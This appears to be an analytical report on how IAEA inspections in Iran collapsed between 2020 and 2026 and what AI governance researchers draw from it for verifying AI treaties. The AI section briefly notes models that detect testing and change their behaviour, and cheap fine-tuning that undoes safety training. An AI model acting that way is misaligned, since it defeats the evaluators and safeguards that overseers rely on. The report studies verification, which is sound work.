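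Iran announced the same day that it would open another enrichment plant and install better centrifuges at Fordow. It told the agency that the new plant was at Esfahan, and inspectors planned to go there on 13 June. They cancelled the visit because Israel attacked Iran that day.

### Whether the agency was impartial

Iran had accused the agency of political bias before the attack, and afterwards Iranian officials also accused it of giving Israel a pretext for war. Some of their arguments were stronger than others.

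Iran's claim that the 2015 resolution had closed the whole subject was weak, because Iran had accepted in August 2020 that the inquiry concerned material subject to safeguards. Its complaint that Grossi gave so much space in 2025 to Lavisan-Shian and Marivan was stronger, because the agency had said it had no more questions about those sites. Grossi would answer that the Board had asked for an account of past issues as well as present ones. The agency also distinguished between issues that were "no longer outstanding" and issues that were resolved, which is precise but easy to mistake for changing its requirements partway through. Albright and colleagues complained, by contrast, that Grossi had left out most of what the archive reveals about Iran's weapons work.

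Iran's objection to Israeli intelligence is harder to dismiss. The documents held up fairly well. Inspectors took samples at three places and found uranium at all three, which would be surprising if the information that pointed to them was invented. But checking documents protects the agency only against false ones. Israel could still choose which true ones to hand over and when, so Iran's enemy could help set the inspectors' agenda even if they treated every document fairly. Israel is also not a party to the NPT, so the agency had no comparable authority to investigate Israel's own nuclear programme.

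*Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), a blog post by a long-time member and supporter of the agency's safeguards department, calls the accusation of politicisation unjustified but concedes that some of Iran's points "ring true".

The agency was accused of giving cover for war. The timing looks bad, but Israel could hardly have prepared a campaign on that scale overnight. Grossi had also stated in the report that led to the vote that the agency had no evidence of a current weapons programme, which was inconvenient for anyone seeking a pretext. He repeated the point in 2026, telling NBC News that inspectors had not identified "a systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons", according to Dawn. His statements are a fair defence of the agency's honesty, but they do not establish that Iran had no such programme, because since February 2021 inspectors had been unable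 to demand access to the kinds of places where they might have found one.

Other critics thought the Board had been too lenient. The FDD (2020) wanted it to refer Iran to the Security Council if Iran kept refusing access, and by March 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) called firmer action with a deadline "long overdue". The governments on the Board had reasons to wait, since they wanted to revive the deal and Iran had answered earlier resolutions by removing cameras in 2022 and starting up more centrifuges in 2024.

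Yet the agency had most of the evidence by the middle of 2022. Inspectors had samples from all three sites and had found Iran's explanations for them not credible. The agency had also reported that Iran broke its safeguards agreement by not declaring the work at Lavisan-Shian, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2022) pointed out that June. A finding of non-compliance then would have rested on much the same facts as the later one, but would have come three years before the attack instead of one day before it. The agency might have lost some access as a result, though Iran removed the cameras in June 2022 anyway.

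## War, restored sanctions and the loss of access, June 2025 to December 2026

### The strikes and the suspension law

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported in September that it had stopped its inspections for safety reasons when the bombing began, and that Iran had accepted those reasons. Inspectors already in Iran moved to a UN compound in Tehran, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all.

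The attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including all three working enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. Thirteen others were unaffected, including the power station at Bushehr and the research reactor in Tehran.

Governments worried most about Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the cylinders that usually hold such uranium are about a metre long and 12 cm wide, and that the whole stock would fit in as few as sixteen. Iran could have moved that many in a few vehicles before the strikes. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and equipment and would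 explain them in due time. Seventeen months later, it still had not said where the uranium was.

On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials said the country remained committed to its safeguards agreement, and that the law only let the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, decide on each request. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The council let some inspectors into Bushehr in August and September to check refuelling. Rauf says Russia had insisted on this because of its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran. Russia also supplies the reactor's fuel, so Iran had a practical reason to open Bushehr that it did not have at Natanz or Fordow.

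### The Cairo arrangement and the return of UN sanctions

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared material and every declared facility, including the bombed sites. Iran agreed to report on their condition, but the text set no date for the report.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started snapback in late August, before the Cairo meeting, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September, nineteen days after it. On 20 October Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had cancelled the Cairo arrangement. JNS's *IAEA* quotes him as saying that Araghchi had warned after the meeting that snapback would make the negotiations "null and void".

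The Europeans' right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October. If they had waited to see whether Iran would open the bombed sites, Iran could have stalled for six weeks and they would have lost that right. Before it would fully restore cooperation, Iran reportedly wanted continued enrichment, no snapback and guarantees against further attacks. But Rauf argues that governments could credibly offer such assurances only after the agency had accounted for Iran's uranium.

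On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to "many of the facilities unaffected" by the attacks (IAEA, 2025). But they had not entered any bombed site. According to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the agency had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo arrangement, and an Iranian letter of 11 November made any cooperation conditional on a decision by the security council.

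### Whether Resolution 2231 expired

On 18 October 2025 Iran told the United Nations that Resolution 2231 had expired that day and that all nuclear-related sanctions had ended with it. That would have been correct if nobody had validly used snapback, but the Europeans held that their use of it had restored the six older sanctions resolutions three weeks earlier. Iran objected that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and Russia supported that objection.

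No court could settle this. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, unlike the United States in 2020, and more governments have acted as if the sanctions are back than did then. The G7 countries promised in November 2026 to keep applying them, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

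The dispute also affected the agency's reporting. On 20 November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement and with the six older resolutions. Those resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) and work on heavy water. The agency's quarterly reports therefore describe Iran as bound by an enrichment ban that the 2015 deal had set aside and that Iran considers void.

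The argument over Resolution 2231 matters less for inspections than it seems to, because Iran's safeguards agreement applies under either reading and neither would bring back the deal's own monitoring.

Iran responded to the Board's resolution the same day with a letter declaring the Cairo arrangement terminated. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That was a weak justification, since Larijani had announced the cancellation a month before the vote.

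### The war that began in February 2026

The IAEA and Iran exchanged letters through the winter. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. Iran replied on 2 February that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

Four days later the agency raised a concern about regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Esfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Commercial satellite images showed the traffic but could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered only that they had been the target of illegal attacks. In a report of 27 February the agency also described activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the purpose without access, according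 to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In the same report the agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium.

Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. The IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months.

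President Trump cited uncertainty about Iran's nuclear programme as part of his justification for the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*. That fits Menton's warning, drawn from Iraq, that a government that shuts out inspectors invites others to assume the worst. But Iranian leaders could conclude from the earlier attack, in June 2025, that giving inspectors access does not protect the country. Inspectors were then in Iran and had verified nearly all of its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States attacked anyway.

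Several nuclear sites were damaged in 2026, though they were not the main targets. By early March, attacks had hit the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, and Iran reported further attacks there. It also reported four attacks on the Bushehr site, where the agency saw in satellite images that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. The heavy water plant near Arak was severely damaged in late March. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and inspectors returned to Bushehr for three days on 1 June.

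### The memorandum of 17 June 2026

When the Board met that month, Grossi called communication with Tehran "broken", and the United States was pressing for a resolution demanding answers about the enriched uranium, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*. Within days the US government had agreed to a document under which all the Board's resolutions on Iran would end.

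Trump and Pezeshkian signed this memorandum of understanding on 17 June, one in Versailles and the other in Tehran. It had fourteen paragraphs and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal. A US official read it aloud to reporters, and Axios' *READ* warns that its transcript may be inexact in places. On verification, it was much thinner than the 2015 deal:

| | 2015 deal | 2026 memorandum |
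|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's job | Verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments | Supervise dilution of enriched uranium |
| Access | Daily visits to enrichment plants, and a procedure with deadlines for undeclared places | No provision |
| Supervising the agreement | A Joint Commission with eight members | An "executive mechanism" with no stated members |
| Start of sanctions relief | After the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps | Oil waivers immediately on signing |
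| The Board's resolutions on Iran | The powers would ask the Board to close the file after the agency's assessment | The United States would end them on a schedule to be agreed |

The IAEA appears in paragraph 8, which concerns Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the stock by a method they had yet to choose, with "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA" as the minimum. Down-blending means mixing enriched uranium with material that contains less U-235. To bring 440.9 kg at 60% down to 5%, Iran would have to add about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium. A bomb-maker could still use the mixture, but would have to do much more enrichment. If an operator left 2% U-235 in the waste, making one bomb's worth from the mixture would take about 830 units of separative work, compared with about 62 from the undiluted stock.

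Dilution is also fairly easy to supervise, because inspectors weigh and sample what goes into the mixing tank and what comes out. But this would verify only the uranium that Iran brought to the tank. To establish that Iran had brought all of it, inspectors would need Iran's records and access to the places where it might have kept the rest, and the memorandum provided for neither.

Paragraph 9 had a similar weakness. Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme during the talks, but no inspector had measured the enriched uranium for a year or counted the centrifuges in the bombed plants. Nobody outside Iran could have said what the status quo was, so a breach would have been hard to prove.

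The order of steps in the memorandum also removed the leverage the agency had in 2016, when sanctions relief depended on its report. Talks on the nuclear terms would begin only once both sides had begun carrying out the terms on the ceasefire, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds. The US Treasury soon licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. Iran could therefore earn money under the memorandum for two months without admitting inspectors to any bombed site.

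The United States promised more on resolutions than it could deliver. Paragraph 7 listed the resolutions of the Board and the Security Council among the "sanctions" that the United States would terminate. But the United States has one of the Board's 35 seats, and France and the United Kingdom, which had restored the UN sanctions only nine months earlier, have vetoes on the Security Council. The Board's resolutions are also not sanctions. They include the non-compliance finding of June 2025 and the request for quarterly reports on Iran's uranium. The similar promise of 2015 had at least come with a date for the agency's assessment.

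Before the memorandum, the Arms Control Association had urged American negotiators to set dates for Iran's reports and the first inspections, and warned against separate arrangements between the two governments that sidelined the agency. The negotiators did not set those dates. The memorandum's "executive mechanism" could have become such an arrangement, though its design was still open. Grossi was more positive. In the UN's *Press Conference* (2026) of 18 June, he called the recognition of the agency's role "a sound point of departure" and said that the technical work was only beginning.

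### Three accounts of the inspections

American and Iranian negotiators met near Lucerne on 21 and 22 June. Afterwards JD Vance, the US vice president, said the United States, Iran and the agency would discuss inspections that week. On 24 June Grossi told reporters in Japan that "inspections will indeed take place" and that the two sides would soon work out dates, procedures and places.

Kazem Gharibabadi, now Iran's deputy foreign minister, contradicted both men the same day. He wrote that Iran had refused Grossi a meeting in Switzerland, that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities", and that a final agreement would have to settle the matter (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Gharibabadi's account matched the text, which contained no commitment to inspections before a final deal. Grossi may have been trying to build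 momentum, but he had no signed procedure to cite.

The two governments also disagreed about what to do with the uranium after it was diluted. Trump still seemed to want it shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Vance reported good progress on nuclear issues, but Iran's foreign ministry said the Americans had presented their positions without any discussion of details.

The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the memorandum was announced. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, but the 60 days passed without a final deal. By November talks were deadlocked and people were speculating about new strikes.

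In early December Araghchi said that the memorandum was no longer on the agenda, according to Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (2026), published on 8 December. Iran had sent Washington a new proposal through mediators, based largely on the same framework. He said that cooperation with the IAEA would "become possible" if the United States accepted Iran's demands. Iran was now offering the United States, as part of a peace settlement, inspections that a treaty already required it to accept from the IAEA. The headline of *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), published a day earlier by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, attributed both of its statements to the country's nuclear chief.

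### The position at the November 2026 Board

Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 described almost no change at the bombed sites. Inspectors had not entered any of them since June 2025. Since the war began in February 2026 they had inspected only Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September. In the quarter before that visit they had inspected nothing in Iran, as the EU (2026) noted at the September Board.

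The agency's guidelines call for it to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not verified Iran's stock for seventeen months. The figure of 440.9 kg therefore remained an estimate of what Iran had on 13 June 2025. Iran may still have all of it or may have lost some in the bombing, though news reports often give the figure as if it were the current amount. In March Grossi had said the agency believed that a significant amount was in the Esfahan tunnels.

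The report singled out the enrichment plant at Esfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. The agency wrote that it did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel network, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same conclusion. If they are right, Iran may have planned to install centrifuges close to some of its most highly enriched uranium, though nobody has publicly established that it installed any.

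If Iran had still been applying Modified Code 3.1, the agency would have received the plant's design before construction began and would at least have known where the plant was.

### Iran's reasons and the replies

That month Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had good reason to fear another attack, because the United States and Israel had bombed it twice in nine months, the second time two days after a round of negotiations.

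Iran's concern about confidentiality is harder for the agency to answer, because the agency can restrict who reads its files but cannot promise that a member state will not attack. In November 2025 the Board, which includes the United States, had asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Iran said it had no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections would not be used for further attacks. It also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, in a statement reported in Reuters' *US, European countries urge Iran at IAEA meeting to let inspections resume* (2026). If inspectors found the sixteen or so cylinders and reported their location, that information would go to a government that had already bombed the sites where Iran kept such material.

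The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that Iran was "stonewalling". They noted that Grossi had repeatedly said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, and said only Iran could change the situation. This was a fair answer to any claim that the sites were still too dangerous to visit, but it did not address Iran's fear that a visit would help the next attack. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026) reported that Russia and China joined Iran in calling dialogue the only solution.

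The agency's actual requests weaken Iran's case. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the new Esfahan plant at the atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran, so nobody would have had to enter a bombed site. By November Iran had still not shown inspectors the plans. Iran had let inspectors into undamaged facilities in late 2025, but in the months after the February attack it opened only Bushehr.

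Iran also changed some of its conditions. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said in August that inspectors could not visit bombed sites without an agreed protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The safeguards agreement has no special rules for inspections during a war. The Cairo arrangement was written to fill that gap, but Iran had terminated it. In late November Eslami ruled out inspections under threat for as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited earlier IAEA resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter, but Iran wanted him to condemn particular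 member states.

The agency suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" and said it could return at short notice. A gradual approach could help with the confidentiality problem. Iran might begin by reporting on undamaged sites and damaged equipment, for example, and disclose the location of its 60% enriched uranium only once it had some assurance against attack. But that would delay verification of the uranium, which is the check governments want most.

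### What inspectors would have to reconstruct

If Iran readmitted them, inspectors would start from records of very different ages:

| Subject | Last reliable information | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | 440.9 kg, June 2025 | Every surviving cylinder, and evidence for any losses |
| Other enriched uranium | About 9,430 kg, June 2025 | The same, for a much larger stock spread over several sites |
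| Centrifuges installed in plants | Over 20,000, June 2025 | Access to the wrecked halls |
| Centrifuges and parts kept elsewhere | February 2021 | Production records and access to workshops |
| The new Esfahan plant | None | Its location and design, then a first visit |

Intact cylinders would be the easiest to verify. Rauf notes that the agency's records from just before the attacks list each tagged cylinder's contents and enrichment level. Inspectors could match the tags against those records, weigh the cylinders and take samples.

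Uranium from broken cylinders would be much harder to account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran presented 400 kg at 60% and said that bombs had scattered the other 41 kg. The missing amount would be almost exactly what the agency counts as enough for one nuclear weapon. Swipe samples could confirm that uranium had leaked in a hall, but could not easily show whether the leak was 41 kg or 5 kg. Inspectors would have to recover and measure contaminated rubble among unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds, and even then they might only be able to estimate a range. Rauf thinks the agency could do the work, and suggests that its experts help Iranian staff recover and sort the material.

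The safeguards agreement would not be enough to verify centrifuges kept outside nuclear facilities, so the Arms Control Association wants Iran to apply the Additional Protocol again. It suggests counting centrifuges early, since missing uranium would be more alarming if advanced centrifuges were missing too. Inspectors would also want to see places such as Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz where the Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme.

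The agency would have to do all this while short of money. Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that member states owed about €135 million in overdue contributions and that salaries were at risk, according to the automated summary in AllMind AI's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The debt was almost fifteen times the €9.2 million a year the agency had once needed to verify the deal. The shortage would make a large and dangerous recovery operation harder to staff, though it was not what kept inspectors out of Iran. The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States pay all the extra costs. That would solve the immediate problem, but Iran would be asked to trust an inspection paid for by a country that had bombed the sites.

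## What AI governance researchers have drawn from the IAEA and the Iran case

### Comparisons made before the attacks on Iran

Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that several academics, companies and governments, as well as the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, proposed an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. At the time, IAEA inspectors were still measuring uranium at Natanz and Fordow.

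*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early study of how well nuclear inspection had caught cheating, compared the verification systems behind non-proliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure, although few states had tried to cheat. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, including IAEA safeguards that focused on plants that states had declared.

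Baker then considered a treaty covering AI training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. States might object that inspections would expose their secrets, cost too much, or have no basis in law or precedent. Nuclear negotiators had overcome comparable objections, so Baker was cautiously optimistic, provided that engineers first found ways to inspect chips without revealing the data on them and that governments started with a limited system they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union had likewise inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

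This kind of track record counts undetected violations, so it leaves out what happened in Iran. The strongest non-proliferation system Baker considers combines a safeguards agreement with the Additional Protocol, which Iran applied from 2016 until February 2021. Iran did not need to deceive inspectors, because it could stop applying the Protocol.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements and wrote that the Iran deal was "undermined when the US withdrew", after Iran had at first complied. But none of the five lessons in their summary concerns a party that leaves. Their main lesson was that verification is essential. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program.

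The Russian and Iranian cases suggest that governments may cut back inspections for reasons other than what the inspectors find. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and later suspended its participation, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. Iran ended the extra monitoring under its nuclear deal over sanctions.

### Whether an "IAEA for AI" would be enough

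In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an international inspectorate for AI might be necessary but would not be sufficient. It would need access to chip supply chains and the largest data centres, and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He wrote that the IAEA arguably had comparable access and credibility, and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". An inspectorate cannot tell governments what to do when a state refuses to follow the rules, or when the rules cover only the worst dangers.

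Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could follow large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He expected a similar problem in AI. A verifier could probably track the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. It might struggle to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Breakout times might be far shorter than Iran's, perhaps hours or even seconds for some critical changes, although Brundage thought the most dangerous activities could still take months.

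Brundage's point about agreed facts holds best for the uranium Iran had declared. Iran disputed most of the agency's findings about undeclared sites, and the agency said it could not rule out hidden centrifuges. A government could therefore accept every figure the IAEA published and still fear that Iran had undeclared material or centrifuges. Brundage also thought it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in place. If so, the attacks are as much evidence of what happens after a deal collapses as of the limits of inspections.

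Other researchers still use the IAEA as a positive model, mainly because advanced AI depends on large physical installations. Belfield agrees with critics that a trained model is intangible, but argues that nuclear inspection methods can still apply because training is a physical process that inspectors can watch, much like enrichment in centrifuges. He expected the largest training run possible by 2030 to draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He also found that AI chips have fewer suppliers to watch than nuclear technology. Only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making the chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporting countries jointly control.

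Belfield rejects the criticism that the IAEA is a failure, saying that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for non-compliance. That is fair about detection, but he wrote in September 2024, before Iran shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants altogether. He acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

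*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the IAEA as one model for a "Compute Pause Button", a plan that combines limits built into chips, a global registry of who holds them, and export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls for an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's to make it safer to share models that anyone can download. The body would oversee a system in which chips produce evidence of what they are running.

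All these plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Gomes notes that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

### The objection that nobody can measure AI capability

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a more basic difficulty. He rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but he argues "AI capabilities have no equivalent". A test can show that a model is able to do something, such as help with a cyberattack, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An inspector can measure a centrifuge plant's uranium without being as capable as the plant's designers, but Rost thinks people who test an AI system may have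 to be as capable as the system.

The objection is strongest against a rule about what models may be able to do. It is weaker against a limit on chips or on the size of training runs, since both are physical. The Iran deal also combined things that were easier and harder to verify. Inspectors had good tools for checking centrifuges and uranium but few for Section T, which banned computer models of nuclear explosions, and they could never prove that Iran had no secret plant. But a bomb still required uranium, so inspectors could concentrate on a material they knew how to measure. An AI verifier would have to use computing power as a proxy for danger, and computing power is much less closely linked to danger than uranium is to a bomb.

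### A draft agreement with two national verifiers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility.

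The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body with a Director-General and technical staff, like the IAEA's, but leaves the most important checks to the United States and China.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the chip register and the list of permitted training methods | The technical body |
| Approving a training run between the two limits | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse |
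| Looking for hidden chips and secret research | Member states' intelligence services, which could pass information to the body |
| Ordering an inspection of a suspicious site | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus |
| Assessing compliance | The United States and China, each for itself |

The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced. Scher and colleagues expect that neither would trust a conclusion its own analysts could not check. They also see no need to give the body its own spy service, because any government that feared superintelligence would already be watching its rivals.

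In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA's own staff inspected the sites and drew the technical conclusions, and the agency did not pass all its raw data to Washington or Tehran's other rivals. Under the draft, the United States and China could not accuse the shared body of hiding evidence from them, but the world would have no independent judge if their analysts interpreted the same data differently.

The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. Once the council ordered an inspection, the state concerned would have 24 hours to open the site. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the order, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Iran never had that power in the Joint Commission, at least under the deal's written terms.

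### What a verifier could check

The most detailed technical studies are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper. The RAND paper divides verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. A verifier must establish that owners are using their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using large numbers of undeclared chips.

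Counting chips is the easiest part. Scher and Thiergart say that if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. In future, chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than about 150 km from the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

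Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder. One proposed method, compute accounting, works like the IAEA's accounting for uranium. The operator lists every job, and verifiers rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifiers then check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a banned training run.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and verifiers confirm what the chips were doing for 6.6 million of them, or 92%. The remaining 600,000 chip-hours would still be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could complete in about 560,000 chip-hours at half their maximum speed.

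Inspectors might instead limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions, so a slow connection could prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site.

The RAND team describes six sources of evidence, which a verifier could combine so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

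| Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside chips that record their activity | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems, and states may distrust the chips' makers |
| Devices that copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Verifiers also need trusted computers to analyse the results |
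| Whistleblowers | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could use the last three methods with relatively little preparation. They also expect that cheaters could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The human sources need no new technology, but an agreement would have to give inspectors the right to interview people, which even the Additional Protocol does not do.

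By August 2026, work on verification technology was still unfinished. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* called on governments to speed it up so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements.

### Algorithms, small sites and copied models

Limits on algorithm research are difficult to verify because a few people with ordinary computers can do the research. The draft treaty would restrict some of it and have inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them seems feasible. They concede that a small group working on a different approach to AI could escape notice.

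Better algorithms would also make every other check harder. The draft's authors use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. They calculate that 16 H100s, the most an owner could keep without monitoring, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. They would therefore need about 100 weeks for 10²⁴. If progress continued at that rate, the time needed to match the capability of the same model would fall quickly:

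| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | About two years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About eight months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 11 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | About nine days |

Faster progress would shorten these times further. The treaty's limits therefore depend on its restrictions on research, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to check. A verifier could lower the limits each year, but would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones.

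Small sites are already a problem, because developers can spread one training run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run too large for any one of them. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for suspicious buildings. The rotor counts in the Iran deal worked similarly and had the same limitation: chips that left the factory before the count began may never enter the register. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and register their existing large clusters.

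Copying a model has no close nuclear equivalent. If inspectors find the expected amount of uranium in a sealed cylinder, they know nobody has taken that material elsewhere. A model consists of stored numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy them without changing the original. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring everything that leaves it.

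That does not help once a developer has published the weights. The draft treaty would not try to stop people from using such models, only from retraining them on a large scale. But making a model more dangerous may take so little computing power that no limit on the size of training runs would prevent it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

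### Who would check the pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking for a slowdown yet.

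The signatories did not name a verifier in their request. According to SiliconANGLE, they said the necessary tools did not yet exist. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that these tools would be needed because a company or country that slowed down alone could lose its lead, so each would want to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement. In September the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss the idea at their AI dialogue that month.

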